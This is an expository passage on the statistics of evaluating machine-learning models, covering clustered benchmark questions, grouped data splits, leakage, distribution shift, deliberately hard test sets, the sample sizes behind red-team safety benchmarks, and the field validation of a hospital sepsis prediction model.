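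### How often the intervals contain the true accuracy

A larger standard error may still be too small. To test this, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true accuracy. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual intervals when there are many independent questions.

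With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall that clustering did not cause. The intervals did worse on smaller tests, partly because they shrink to zero width when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the fault Langford pointed out. This also happened with real models on a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions.

To simulate clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues drew an overall accuracy $\theta$, then an accuracy for each cluster scattered around $\theta$, and then the answers. On small tests, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with the right coverage. The clustered formula fails because it has to estimate the variation between clusters from the few clusters in the test. With only one cluster, the deviations from the average add up to zero, so the clustered standard error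 is almost zero whatever the model's answers.

Their alternative is a Bayesian credible interval. Its prior distribution makes every overall accuracy equally likely and allows a range of correlations within clusters. The method draws many pairs of accuracy and correlation from the prior and weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed answers. The interval covers the middle 95% of the weighted accuracies. In the clustered simulations, this was the only method with the right coverage at every test size.

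That success is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulated accuracies came from the same prior that the method assumes. An exact Bayesian 95% interval must then contain the true value 95% of the time, averaged over the prior. The review *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) accordingly describes the coverage as adequate when one can specify appropriate priors. Bowyer and colleagues also tried accuracies from other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally had coverage no worse than that of the usual ones.

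The correlation within the simulated clusters was also unusually strong. Under the simulation's prior, it is above 0.5 in 63% of simulated tests and almost never as low as the value of about 0.1 found on RACE-H. So the clustered results are more relevant to a benchmark like DROP, though DROP has far more clusters.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, repeated this kind of comparison with simulated scores and small samples from real benchmarks. For one model's right-or-wrong answers, he largely agrees with Bowyer and colleagues. Like them, he favours the Wilson interval and warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed scores. But he found that their Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. This is probably because the method draws its 10,000 samples from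 the prior, and as the data accumulate, fewer of those samples fit the answers well enough to carry much weight. The method for clusters also samples from the prior, so it could have the same weakness on large benchmarks.

### Many problems from few sources

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured coverage on a small language model's real answers to GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by filling in templates with different details. The model answered 20 variants of each of 250 templates, and Qiu treated its accuracy over this whole pool as the true accuracy. He then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems, varying the number of templates while keeping the mix of difficulty fixed.

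| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, because its formula uses the number of problems and doesn't account for templates. But with ten templates, the 100 problems gave an estimate only about as precise as 13 independent problems would. The 99% in the top row is above 95% because a test with 100 templates includes a large share of the 250 in the pool, so its average stays closer to the pool's average than the formula predicts.

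The last column comes from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates, much like a clustered standard error. It improved coverage a great deal, but coverage was still too low with ten templates. Qiu's other experiment used public results for 129 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. When all 40 tasks in a test came from one repository, every bootstrap resample contained the same tasks, so the interval had zero width and its coverage was 0%. The ordinary interval, which ignores repositories, still covered the true score 83% of the time. Only about 3% of the variation in outcomes was between repositories, so ignoring that variation did less harm than trying to estimate it from a single repository.

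Qiu proposes estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier systems' results on the same benchmark. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect brought coverage to 93–98% on the GSM-Symbolic tests with repeated templates, and to 94–95% on SWE-bench, where three earlier submissions were enough to estimate the correlation. But the correlation varied considerably between submissions, so a typical value may not suit a particular model. The method also worked poorly for a different score, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. With ten templates, coverage for that score was only 76%.

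### Comparing many models on the same questions

As on ImageNet, models tend to make similar mistakes on the same questions, which makes comparisons between them more precise. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error from these differences. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the estimated difference is half what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated.

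Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the approach to any number of models. The score of model $m$ on question $i$ is

$$s_{i,m} = \mu + \alpha_m + \delta_i + \gamma_{i,m},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is the model's advantage, $\delta_i$ is the effect of the question on every model, and $\gamma_{i,m}$ is noise. A single test then asks whether all the models are equally good, by comparing the variation between models with the noise that remains once the question effects have been removed. With two models, the result is the same as for a test on the differences.

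Comparing every pair of models raises the chance of finding a spurious difference, and the single test avoids this problem. Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level found at least one spurious difference in 19% of runs. The single test found a spurious difference in 5% of runs. Applying a Bonferroni correction to the pairwise tests, which requires stronger evidence for each pair, lowered their rate to 4%.

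He also compared six small language models on 1,497 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly at the 5% level, and three remained significant after the correction. Nobody knows the models' true accuracies, so the other two differences could still be real.

For clustered questions, he adds a cluster effect that is the same for every model, so it cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. But some passages may suit one model better than another. The score differences within a passage are then correlated, and this version of the statistical model makes the comparison look more precise than it is. Miller's clustered formula, applied to the differences, accounts for this correlation.

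### The same data split at random and by group

So far the model was fixed and only the error bars were in question. Grouping matters more when an evaluator uses part of the data to make a decision about the rest. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) studies detectors that may decline to answer. An evaluator uses labelled calibration examples to choose a threshold for answering, so that an upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered cases stays within a set limit. If the calibration examples and later cases are exchangeable, the true error rate exceeds that limit in at most 10% of repetitions.

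Zhou and Wang generated six artificial groups that differed in how common errors were and how well the detector's score predicted them. In the random split, all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data. In the grouped split, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. They ran each version 100 times. These are the results for thresholds based on the exact binomial bound:

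| Error budget | Runs over budget, random split | Runs over budget, split by group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% |

With 100 runs, 11% is compatible with the permitted 10%, but 27% and 30% are not. Evaluators who relied on the observed error rate without a confidence bound exceeded a 10% budget in 49% of runs under both splits. The random split didn't protect them because they had ignored sampling error.

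The results on real data varied more. For a detector of AI-generated images, Zhou and Wang calibrated on pictures from four image generators and tested on three others. At a 20% budget, the exact bound failed in 6% of runs, which is within the permitted rate, compared with none under random splits. For detectors that identify faulty machines by their sound, at a 40% budget, holding out whole machine types raised the failure rate from 0–2% to 18–26% for three of the four scoring methods.

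A few hard groups caused most of these failures. In the audio experiment with one scoring method, the bound failed in 63% of the runs that had valves in the test data and in none of the others. Zhou and Wang also tried setting a separate threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. On the artificial data, this cut the failure rate at a 10% budget from 27% to 1%, but it also cut the share of cases the detector answered from 62% to 2%.

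### Dependence or distribution shift?

Zhou and Wang correctly attribute the extra failures to the loss of exchangeability, but one could equally attribute them to distribution shift, because the test groups differed from the calibration groups. Which description is more useful depends on where the groups in deployment come from. If they come from the same population as the test groups, the evaluator has a small sample of groups and should collect more. If deployment brings a new kind of group, such as a machine unlike any tested so far, more groups of the old kind may not help.

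Qiu gives an example in which confidence intervals failed because the mix of problems changed from test to test, although the cause looked like clustering. He divided MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When he made up each test from all the problems in 12 of these combinations, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true score only 58% of the time. Treating the combinations as clusters raised coverage to 95%, which seemed to confirm that related problems were to blame. But when he gave every test the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time, so an evaluator who fixes the mix needs no correction.

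Training adds a complication that was absent from Zhou and Wang's experiment, which used finished detectors. Suppose a hospital has ten X-rays of each of 100 patients and holds out a random fifth of the images. For any held-out X-ray, the chance that the same patient's other nine were all held out too is below one in a million. A classifier could learn to identify patients by their ribs and reproduce their diagnoses. It might then be wrong on 2% of new X-rays of patients in the training data and 15% of X-rays of other patients. The measured error would be 2% with the random split and 15% with a split by patient, even if the held-out patients were no harder to diagnose than the rest.

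Holding out whole hospitals would combine this effect with differences in scanners, staff and patients. The failures that Chekroud and colleagues found between clinical studies also combine several causes, since a new study has new patients and may recruit or measure them differently. An evaluator with data from several hospitals can partly separate the causes by splitting the data by image, then by patient within each hospital, and then by hospital. The rise in error from the image split to the patient split mostly reflects recognition of patients. Any further rise under the hospital split mostly reflects differences between hospitals.

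### Duplicates and leakage

An exact duplicate is the most extreme form of dependence. A duplicate within the test set only adds a question that provides no new information. A test question that duplicates a training example can also bias the score, because the model may have memorised the answer. If a share $c$ of the test questions are such duplicates, the expected held-out loss is

$$c\,L_{\text{copies}} + (1-c)\,L_{\text{new}}.$$

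For example, if a fifth of the questions are duplicates that the model always gets right, and it gets 10% of new questions wrong, its measured error rate will be about 8%.

Near-duplicates are harder to find. Qiu found some in his own experiment, which estimated the correlation on a pilot set of GSM-Symbolic templates and checked it on the others. The templates come in three levels of difficulty, all based on the same 100 original questions. His first split separated the templates within each level, so no template was in both parts. But almost all of the roughly 35 original questions behind the pilot set also appeared in the other part at a different level, and a search for identical text would not have found this overlap.

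He then repeated the analysis with each original question entirely in one part. The results for single attempts hardly changed. For the score based on 16 attempts, coverage with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. This could mean that the overlap had made the method look better than it was, but the new pilot set also had fewer original questions, only 15, and that may explain the whole drop. When Qiu used 24, still without overlap, coverage was 82%.

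This is weak evidence that leakage is harmless in general, since Qiu used the pilot set only to estimate a few variances. A language model with billions of adjustable numbers can retain far more about a test question that appears in its training text. Its developers may also be unable to tell whether that text contains a translated or reworded test question.

### Choosing the unit

These experiments support splitting the data, and counting the sample size, by the unit that will be new in deployment. A hospital that will use its classifier on new patients should keep all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the split and base its margin on the number of patients. A company that plans to sell the classifier to other hospitals should do the same with hospitals. But if the classifier will only read follow-up X-rays of patients already in the training data, holding out whole patients would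 make it look worse than it will be in use, so later X-rays of the same patients would be a better test.

The sample size depends on what counts as a unit. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 repositories. A team that wants to know how a coding system will do on further tasks from those repositories has a sample of 500 tasks, but a team that will use it on unfamiliar repositories has a sample of only 12 repositories. Even if those 12 were a random sample, Hoeffding's one-sided margin for the average repository would be 35 percentage points, and more tasks from the same repositories wouldn't reduce it. A team that doesn't need a strict guarantee would still gain little precision from extra tasks if tasks from one source are much alike. Qiu estimates, for example, that doubling the number of variants per GSM-Symbolic template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation of the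 score by only about 2%.

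## Experiments on shifted and deliberately difficult test sets

A company that plans to sell its classifier to new hospitals can hold out whole hospitals and measure how far accuracy falls there. Researchers have run such tests on many kinds of data, usually to find out which training methods work best after a shift. Their results also show how well the ordinary held-out loss predicts performance after the shift. Other test sets differ from ordinary cases because their designers made them hard on purpose, and scores on those should be interpreted differently.

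### Holding out hospitals, cameras and years

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets in which every example comes from a known source, such as a hospital or a camera. In Camelyon17, a model decides whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue. It trains on patches from three hospitals, and the shifted test uses patches from another hospital. In iWildCam, a model identifies 182 animal species in photos from automatic cameras, and the shifted test uses photos from cameras not used in training. In FMoW, a model learns to classify land use from satellite images taken before 2013, and the shifted test uses images from 2016 onwards.

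| Dataset | What the shifted test holds out | Measure | Ordinary score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | A hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| iWildCam | Cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

(Macro F1 combines missed animals and false alarms for each species, then averages over species so that rare ones count as much as common ones.)

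These scores are out of date. Wizwand, a website that collects published results, lists a shifted accuracy of 95.4% for a 2024 method on its page *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, and a shifted score of 46.0 from 2022 on its page *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*. If the listings are right, newer models do about as well on unfamiliar hospitals and cameras as the first ones did on familiar ones. The listings don't show how much of a gap remains, because the newer models' scores on familiar hospitals and cameras may have risen too.

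A lower score on a shifted test can also mean that the new cases are harder for any model. Koh and colleagues give the example of detecting wheat heads, which is harder in regions where farmers grow wheat more densely. To separate the two causes, one can train another model partly on data from the new source and test it there too. The 48.6% for FMoW comes from such a model, so the fall to 32.3% is not due to harder images. For iWildCam, the ordinary score comes from the training cameras instead. This comparison seems fair because there are hundreds of cameras, split at random. It is less reliable for Camelyon17, where the shifted test has only one hospital.

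Testing on many patches from one unseen hospital doesn't show how accurate a model will be at another. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the original Camelyon17 training method and got 96.6% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 78.7% at one unseen hospital and 67.3% at another. Each unseen hospital supplied tens of thousands of patches. If the patches were independent, Hoeffding's margin for each hospital's accuracy would be below one percentage point, yet the two accuracies differ by more than 11 points.

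The patches within a hospital aren't independent either. *PRISM* (2026) notes that each hospital contributed about ten slides, two or three of which contain most of its tumour patches. Its random split puts patches from the same slide in both the training and test data, so it treats its ordinary scores as upper bounds. The same overlap could explain part of the gap in other Camelyon17 results.

Koh and colleagues also chose datasets that showed large drops. They describe several realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, such as new locations when recognising objects from a car. WILDS is therefore evidence that natural shifts can cause large drops, but it doesn't show how often they do.

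Special training methods rarely helped in these early experiments. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group, raised a toxic-comment detector's worst-group accuracy from 56% to 70%, but did no better than ordinary training on the other nine datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had reported much the same on seven image datasets once ordinary training was carefully tuned. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* later tested methods that use unlabelled data from the new source, which also had limited success.

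### Accuracy on the line

Even if a shift lowers every model's accuracy, the model with the best held-out score might still be the best one to deploy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each model, they compared the accuracy on ordinary held-out data from $P$ with the accuracy on shifted data from $Q$. On many datasets the models fell close to a straight line of the form

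$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under } Q) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under } P) + b,$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. On one of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For FMoW it accounted for 98.4%. The fit was looser for iWildCam, at 88% for models that had first trained on ImageNet and 54% for those that had not. On the datasets where they checked, changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line and hardly ever away from it.

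The domain-adaptation bounds don't predict such a line. They limit the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy, so they make shifted accuracy predictable only when the two are nearly equal. Miller and colleagues found that shifted accuracy was predictable even though it was much lower than ordinary accuracy.

They offer a simplified model that produces the line. Each of two classes is a round cloud of points in $d$ dimensions, and a linear classifier separates the clouds with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also moves them in a random direction. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction that any given classifier uses, so the random move has little effect on its accuracy. The rest of the shift multiplies $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$ by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every classifier,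 up to an error of order $1/\sqrt d$.

Where the line holds, held-out loss can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to how well they will do on shifted data. To predict shifted accuracy, a developer must estimate $a$ and $b$ from labelled shifted examples, though results for a few models may be enough to predict the rest. The ranking is also less reliable for models with similar scores. If the shifted accuracies of the FMoW models had a standard deviation of 10 points, the models would still scatter around the line by about 1.3 points, so a half-point lead would mean little.

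Models trained on other data can follow a different line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on the new one. Miller and colleagues tested models trained only on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, without further training. These models lost less accuracy on the rebuilt test images than models trained on CIFAR-10 did, but they still lost some. This suggests that accuracy drops on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images partly because the usual models were fitted to the original data and partly because the new images are harder for current methods.

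### Where the line breaks

On Camelyon17, ordinary and shifted accuracy did not follow a line. Among models with an ordinary accuracy of 95%, shifted accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide are similar. When Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a dataset with altered copies of a few images, repetition in the test set increased the spread much more than repetition in the training set did.

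Even a simple shift can break the pattern. For CIFAR-10 images with added random noise of equal strength in every direction, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the images.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data did worse on shifted data. On such datasets, a researcher who keeps only the model with the best held-out score will discard the best models for the new setting.

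For example, if one ward stamps its X-rays, a classifier that relies more heavily on the stamp gets a better held-out score at that hospital and a worse one wherever the stamp is missing or means something else. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that held-out and shifted accuracy rise together on popular benchmarks because their shifts don't make such shortcuts harmful. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) mentions related evidence from the makers of NICO++, a later benchmark, who measured covariate and concept shift in earlier datasets and found only a narrow range of shifts.

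Averages can also hide a reversal within one test set. In widely used shift benchmarks, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found groups of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. Some of these groups contained over half of the shifted test set. Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital had high average accuracy at a second hospital but were the worst on up to 75% of its patients, according to MIT EECS's news article about the work, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*.

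Suppose classifier A beats classifier B at the first hospital. At the second, one group makes up 60% of patients. A is right on 78% of that group and 90% of the other patients, while B is right on 80% and 82%. A's overall accuracy is 82.8% and B's is 80.8%, although B is more accurate on the group that makes up most of the patients.

Salaudeen and colleagues picked the groups by looking at results, so chance could produce part of the pattern. The reversal is convincing to the extent that it also appears for models they did not use in the search. However, they report that the groups are semantically coherent, which chance alone would not explain.

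A developer can therefore trust the held-out ranking under a shift only if they have some reason, beyond the held-out results, to think that every useful shortcut will keep working.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Hospitals usually have plenty of new X-rays before they have any diagnoses for them. Researchers have proposed several methods for estimating a model's accuracy on these unlabelled images. One of them, ATC, uses the model's confidence. If the model is right on 95% of the labelled test X-rays, the evaluator finds the confidence level that 95% of them exceed. If only 88% of the new X-rays exceed that level, the predicted accuracy is 88%. Another method, Agreement, uses how often separately trained models give the same answer.

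*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such predictions with actual accuracies. In one experiment, it used PACS, a dataset of photos and artistic images in seven categories, and calculated the rank correlation for each category separately. Rank correlation is 1 if the predictions put the results in exactly the right order and 0 if there is no relation. Agreement scored between 0.84 and 0.92 on six categories and 0.68 on the seventh. MaNo, which uses the network's raw output scores, got 0.28 to 0.51. Even a perfect rank correlation would not show that the predicted accuracies were correct, because predictions that are all ten points too high can still be in the right order.

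All the methods in the benchmark did poorly on datasets where some feature is strongly but misleadingly associated with the right answer. This is expected, because if the ward's stamp appears on healthy patients' films at a new hospital, a classifier that relies on the stamp will be confident and wrong, and a second classifier that also relies on it will agree. The impossibility results for domain adaptation show that no method works in every case. The benchmarked methods work when confidence or agreement keeps its usual relation to accuracy, which the hospital can't confirm without labels.

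### Inputs altered to cause errors

The simplified model behind the line assumes that the shift is unrelated to the classifiers. Miller and colleagues point out that someone who knows the classifiers could choose a direction of shift for which the line no longer holds. Suppose two linear classifiers each have an accuracy of 97.7%, and the clouds move by twice their spread. In 100,000 dimensions, a random move of that size leaves both accuracies almost unchanged. A move of the same size aimed at the first classifier reduces that classifier's accuracy to 50%. If the second classifier's direction is 60 degrees from the first's, the second's accuracy falls to 84%.

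In image classification, researchers often ask whether any small change to an input can make a model wrong. For a set $B(x)$ of permitted changes to the input $x$, the quantity of interest is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(X)} \ell(f(x'),Y)\Big].$$

The worst-case error rate is the probability that a case from $P$ has at least one permitted version on which the model fails. If an evaluator draws the original cases independently and finds the worst version of each, Hoeffding's inequality applies as usual, because each loss still depends on only one case. A search may miss the worst version, which makes the measured loss too low. The score also doesn't estimate how often anyone will meet such inputs. Zhao notes that a guarantee of this kind may need a threat model, which is an assumption about what an attacker can do, and that natural shifts don't supply one.

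Comparisons are fair only if the evaluator searches for difficult inputs separately for each model. In the example with two linear classifiers, separate searches would bring both down to 50% accuracy. Reusing the inputs found for the first would give 50% and 84%, making the second look far more robust than it is. With other kinds of model, separate searches can reveal real differences. Miller and colleagues observe that models with similar ordinary accuracy can have very different accuracy on such inputs, depending on their training.

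### Questions written to defeat a model

People can also build a test set by writing questions until a particular model gets them wrong. If they keep only the questions it got wrong, that model scores 0% on the set however good it is, so its score doesn't estimate an error rate over any natural population of questions. The share of all attempted questions that the model got wrong is more informative, but it depends on the writers' skill and patience as well as on the model.

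A second model's score depends largely on how similar it is to the first. The 66 ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues compared allow a rough estimate for sets made up of one model's mistakes. The models averaged about 74.5% accuracy, and in a typical pair, one model was right and the other wrong on 15% of images. If two models had exactly that accuracy, only the first would misclassify 7.5% of images, and both would misclassify 18%. On a test set of the first model's mistakes, the first would have an error rate of 100% and the second about 71%, although they are equally accurate overall. The difference might be larger or smaller when people write their own questions, but it would have the same cause.

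### Questions kept because current models failed

Another way to make a hard test is to collect questions and then discard those that existing models can answer. This can make new models look better or worse than they are relative to the old ones. All 66 ImageNet models were wrong about 4.7% of the images, or about 2,350 of the 50,000. On a test made of those images, all 66 would score zero, even though their overall accuracies are very different. A new model with unusual strengths might score 20% and rank first, even if it were worse than most of them on ordinary images.

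Keeping only the questions a language model failed can create a false appearance of progress, because the model may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 5,000 easy questions and a 30% chance for each of 5,000 hard ones. It tries each question once, and the test set keeps its failures, about 500 easy questions and 3,500 hard ones. If the same model tries those 4,000 again, it will get about 1,500 right, raising its score from 0% to 37.5% even though the model hasn't changed.

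Filtering also raises the proportion of questions with errors in the answer key. If 200 of 10,000 questions have a wrong official answer, a model that knows 80% of the true answers fails about 1,960 of the sound questions and nearly all the faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 9%. A better filtering model leaves a higher share, 29% if it knows 95% of the answers. Experts then need to check the remaining questions, and a model's highest attainable score may be well below 100%.

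### What red-team results can establish

Companies that develop language models employ red teams, people who try to provoke harmful answers, and test their models on fixed lists of hostile prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives three conditions for inferring safety in deployment from such tests. The sample must be large enough, the test prompts must represent those in deployment, and good behaviour must extend beyond the prompts tested.

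Much of her analysis concerns the first condition. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a newer one to 0.5%. The power to detect this improvement is 22.6% with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 18.7% with HarmBench's 400. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

It is easier to show that one model's rate of harmful answers is not high. If the true rate is 1%, a model has a 0.5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 independent prompts. The chance rises to 59% if the rate is 0.1%, and to 95% if it is 0.01%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

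She also calculates how much a result should change someone's mind. With $n$ prompts, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of a harm rate $p_u$ over a lower rate $p_s$ by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that the true rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% are multiplied by 0.77, so the result is nearly uninformative. A single harmful answer multiplies those odds by 1.54, which is somewhat stronger evidence. When the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a result with no harmful answers multiplies the odds of the higher rate by about 0.07. Even one harmful answer then favours the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would normally produce about five.

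This makes the clean result sound more reassuring than it should. The result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1%, but 0.5% still means 5,000 harmful answers in a million. Kaur also acknowledges that she assumed the harm rates and has no measurements of them for these benchmarks. The eight test suites in her comparison don't all measure harm, since XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests.

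When a red team adapts its prompts to earlier answers, the sample size is the number of separate campaigns, so an expert who tries 100 prompts in one campaign has run one trial. One trial can still be very informative. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by 1/9. If it would succeed against 85% of safe models and still 90% of unsafe ones, a failure multiplies the odds by only 2/3. A high success rate against one model is therefore not enough to judge the method. Evaluators should also try it on a model they know to be unsafe and one they know to be acceptable, though the second kind is harder to find.

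On the second condition, Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A clean result on the benchmark prompts does not by itself limit the harm rate in deployment. But the real queries were a sample of ordinary use, and Kaur accepts that the benchmarks may resemble the prompts of actual attackers. She knew of no large public collection of such prompts.

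The third condition fails if a model has only learned to refuse certain wordings. To check for this, evaluators can test reworded requests and kinds of attack that the developers did not use in training, and report the difference in success rates.

### The case for difficult test sets

Difficult test sets reveal failures that random samples miss. A random sample of 1,000 requests will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000, but a tester who suspects a weakness can aim every request at it and may find the failure quickly. One reproducible failure proves that the model can fail in that way, however many other tests it passes. The developers can then try to fix it, even without knowing how often it would occur in ordinary use.

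Harder questions can also reduce the number needed to compare two models. Telling apart models with error rates of 2% and 3% takes about 3,800 independent questions for each model, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If their error rates on harder questions are 20% and 30%, about 290 are enough. This advantage holds only if the questions were chosen without using either model's failures. For example, a panel of teachers could rate the questions for difficulty before anyone ran a model on them. The better model on hard questions may still be worse on easy ones, so a developer who expects mostly easy questions in use should include some easy questions in the test.

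An evaluator who has the full pool of questions can favour hard ones and still estimate the average over the pool. To do this, the evaluator gives each question a known probability of inclusion and weights the results as in the earlier X-ray example. Most makers of difficult tests can't do this, because they have no list of the questions they might have asked.

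## Observations of systems in use

Once a model is in use, evaluators can label some of its real cases and compare the results with the developer's estimate, without having to assume that the test cases resemble the deployment cases. But field results have their own problems, because people act on the model's predictions and the right answers may arrive late or never.

### A sepsis model at other hospitals

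Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's extreme response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released a model that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

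*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model's scores across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The 95% interval was 0.62 to 0.64, so sampling error can't explain the difference from the developer's reported AUC. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of sepsis cases.

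Much of the gap probably comes from how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary. Epic also dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official US ones and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. The model's use of antibiotic orders as an input may also contribute to the gap. A model can do well on Epic's test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor.

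A model's accuracy also depends on the hospital. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran the original model alongside its successor at four health systems. Using the same definition of sepsis at all four, they found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A validation only at the site with the highest AUC would have seemed to confirm Epic's figure.

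For the second version, Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and the outside study found 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 encounters. The developer's estimate held up fairly well after each site had tuned the model on its own past patients. But the alert threshold a hospital needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients within one hospital, so it can be similar at hospitals that need different thresholds. If the Michigan hospital, which needed a threshold of 14, had used 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

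A model's measured AUC can depend as much on the unit of evaluation as on the hospital. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of the sepsis model on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Its AUC was 0.86 when each stay counted once, by its highest score, and 0.62 when each prediction counted separately, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

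The first method inflates the model's score. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the eight hours before onset, so it doesn't count any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for less than five hours, which left little time for false alarms. The second method also compares patients at the same hour of their stay, which seems harder. Wong and colleagues got 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions, with tuned models and a 12-hour window, so the 0.62 may not apply elsewhere. Still, a nurse receives alerts one prediction at a time. Counted by prediction, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 when Tuttle and colleagues counted by stay.

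### When doctors act on the predictions

The Boston hospitals ran the model without showing doctors its scores, but doctors at the four health systems in the other study did see alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis requires both, so alerts could create some of the labels that make them look accurate. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals adopted the new version, which is somewhat reassuring, but these hospitals already had alerts from the old version.

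Successful treatment can make correct warnings look like false alarms. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of the heart attacks. The share of warnings counted as correct then falls from 60% to 20%, although the model has helped 40 people. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such actions "confounding medical interventions".

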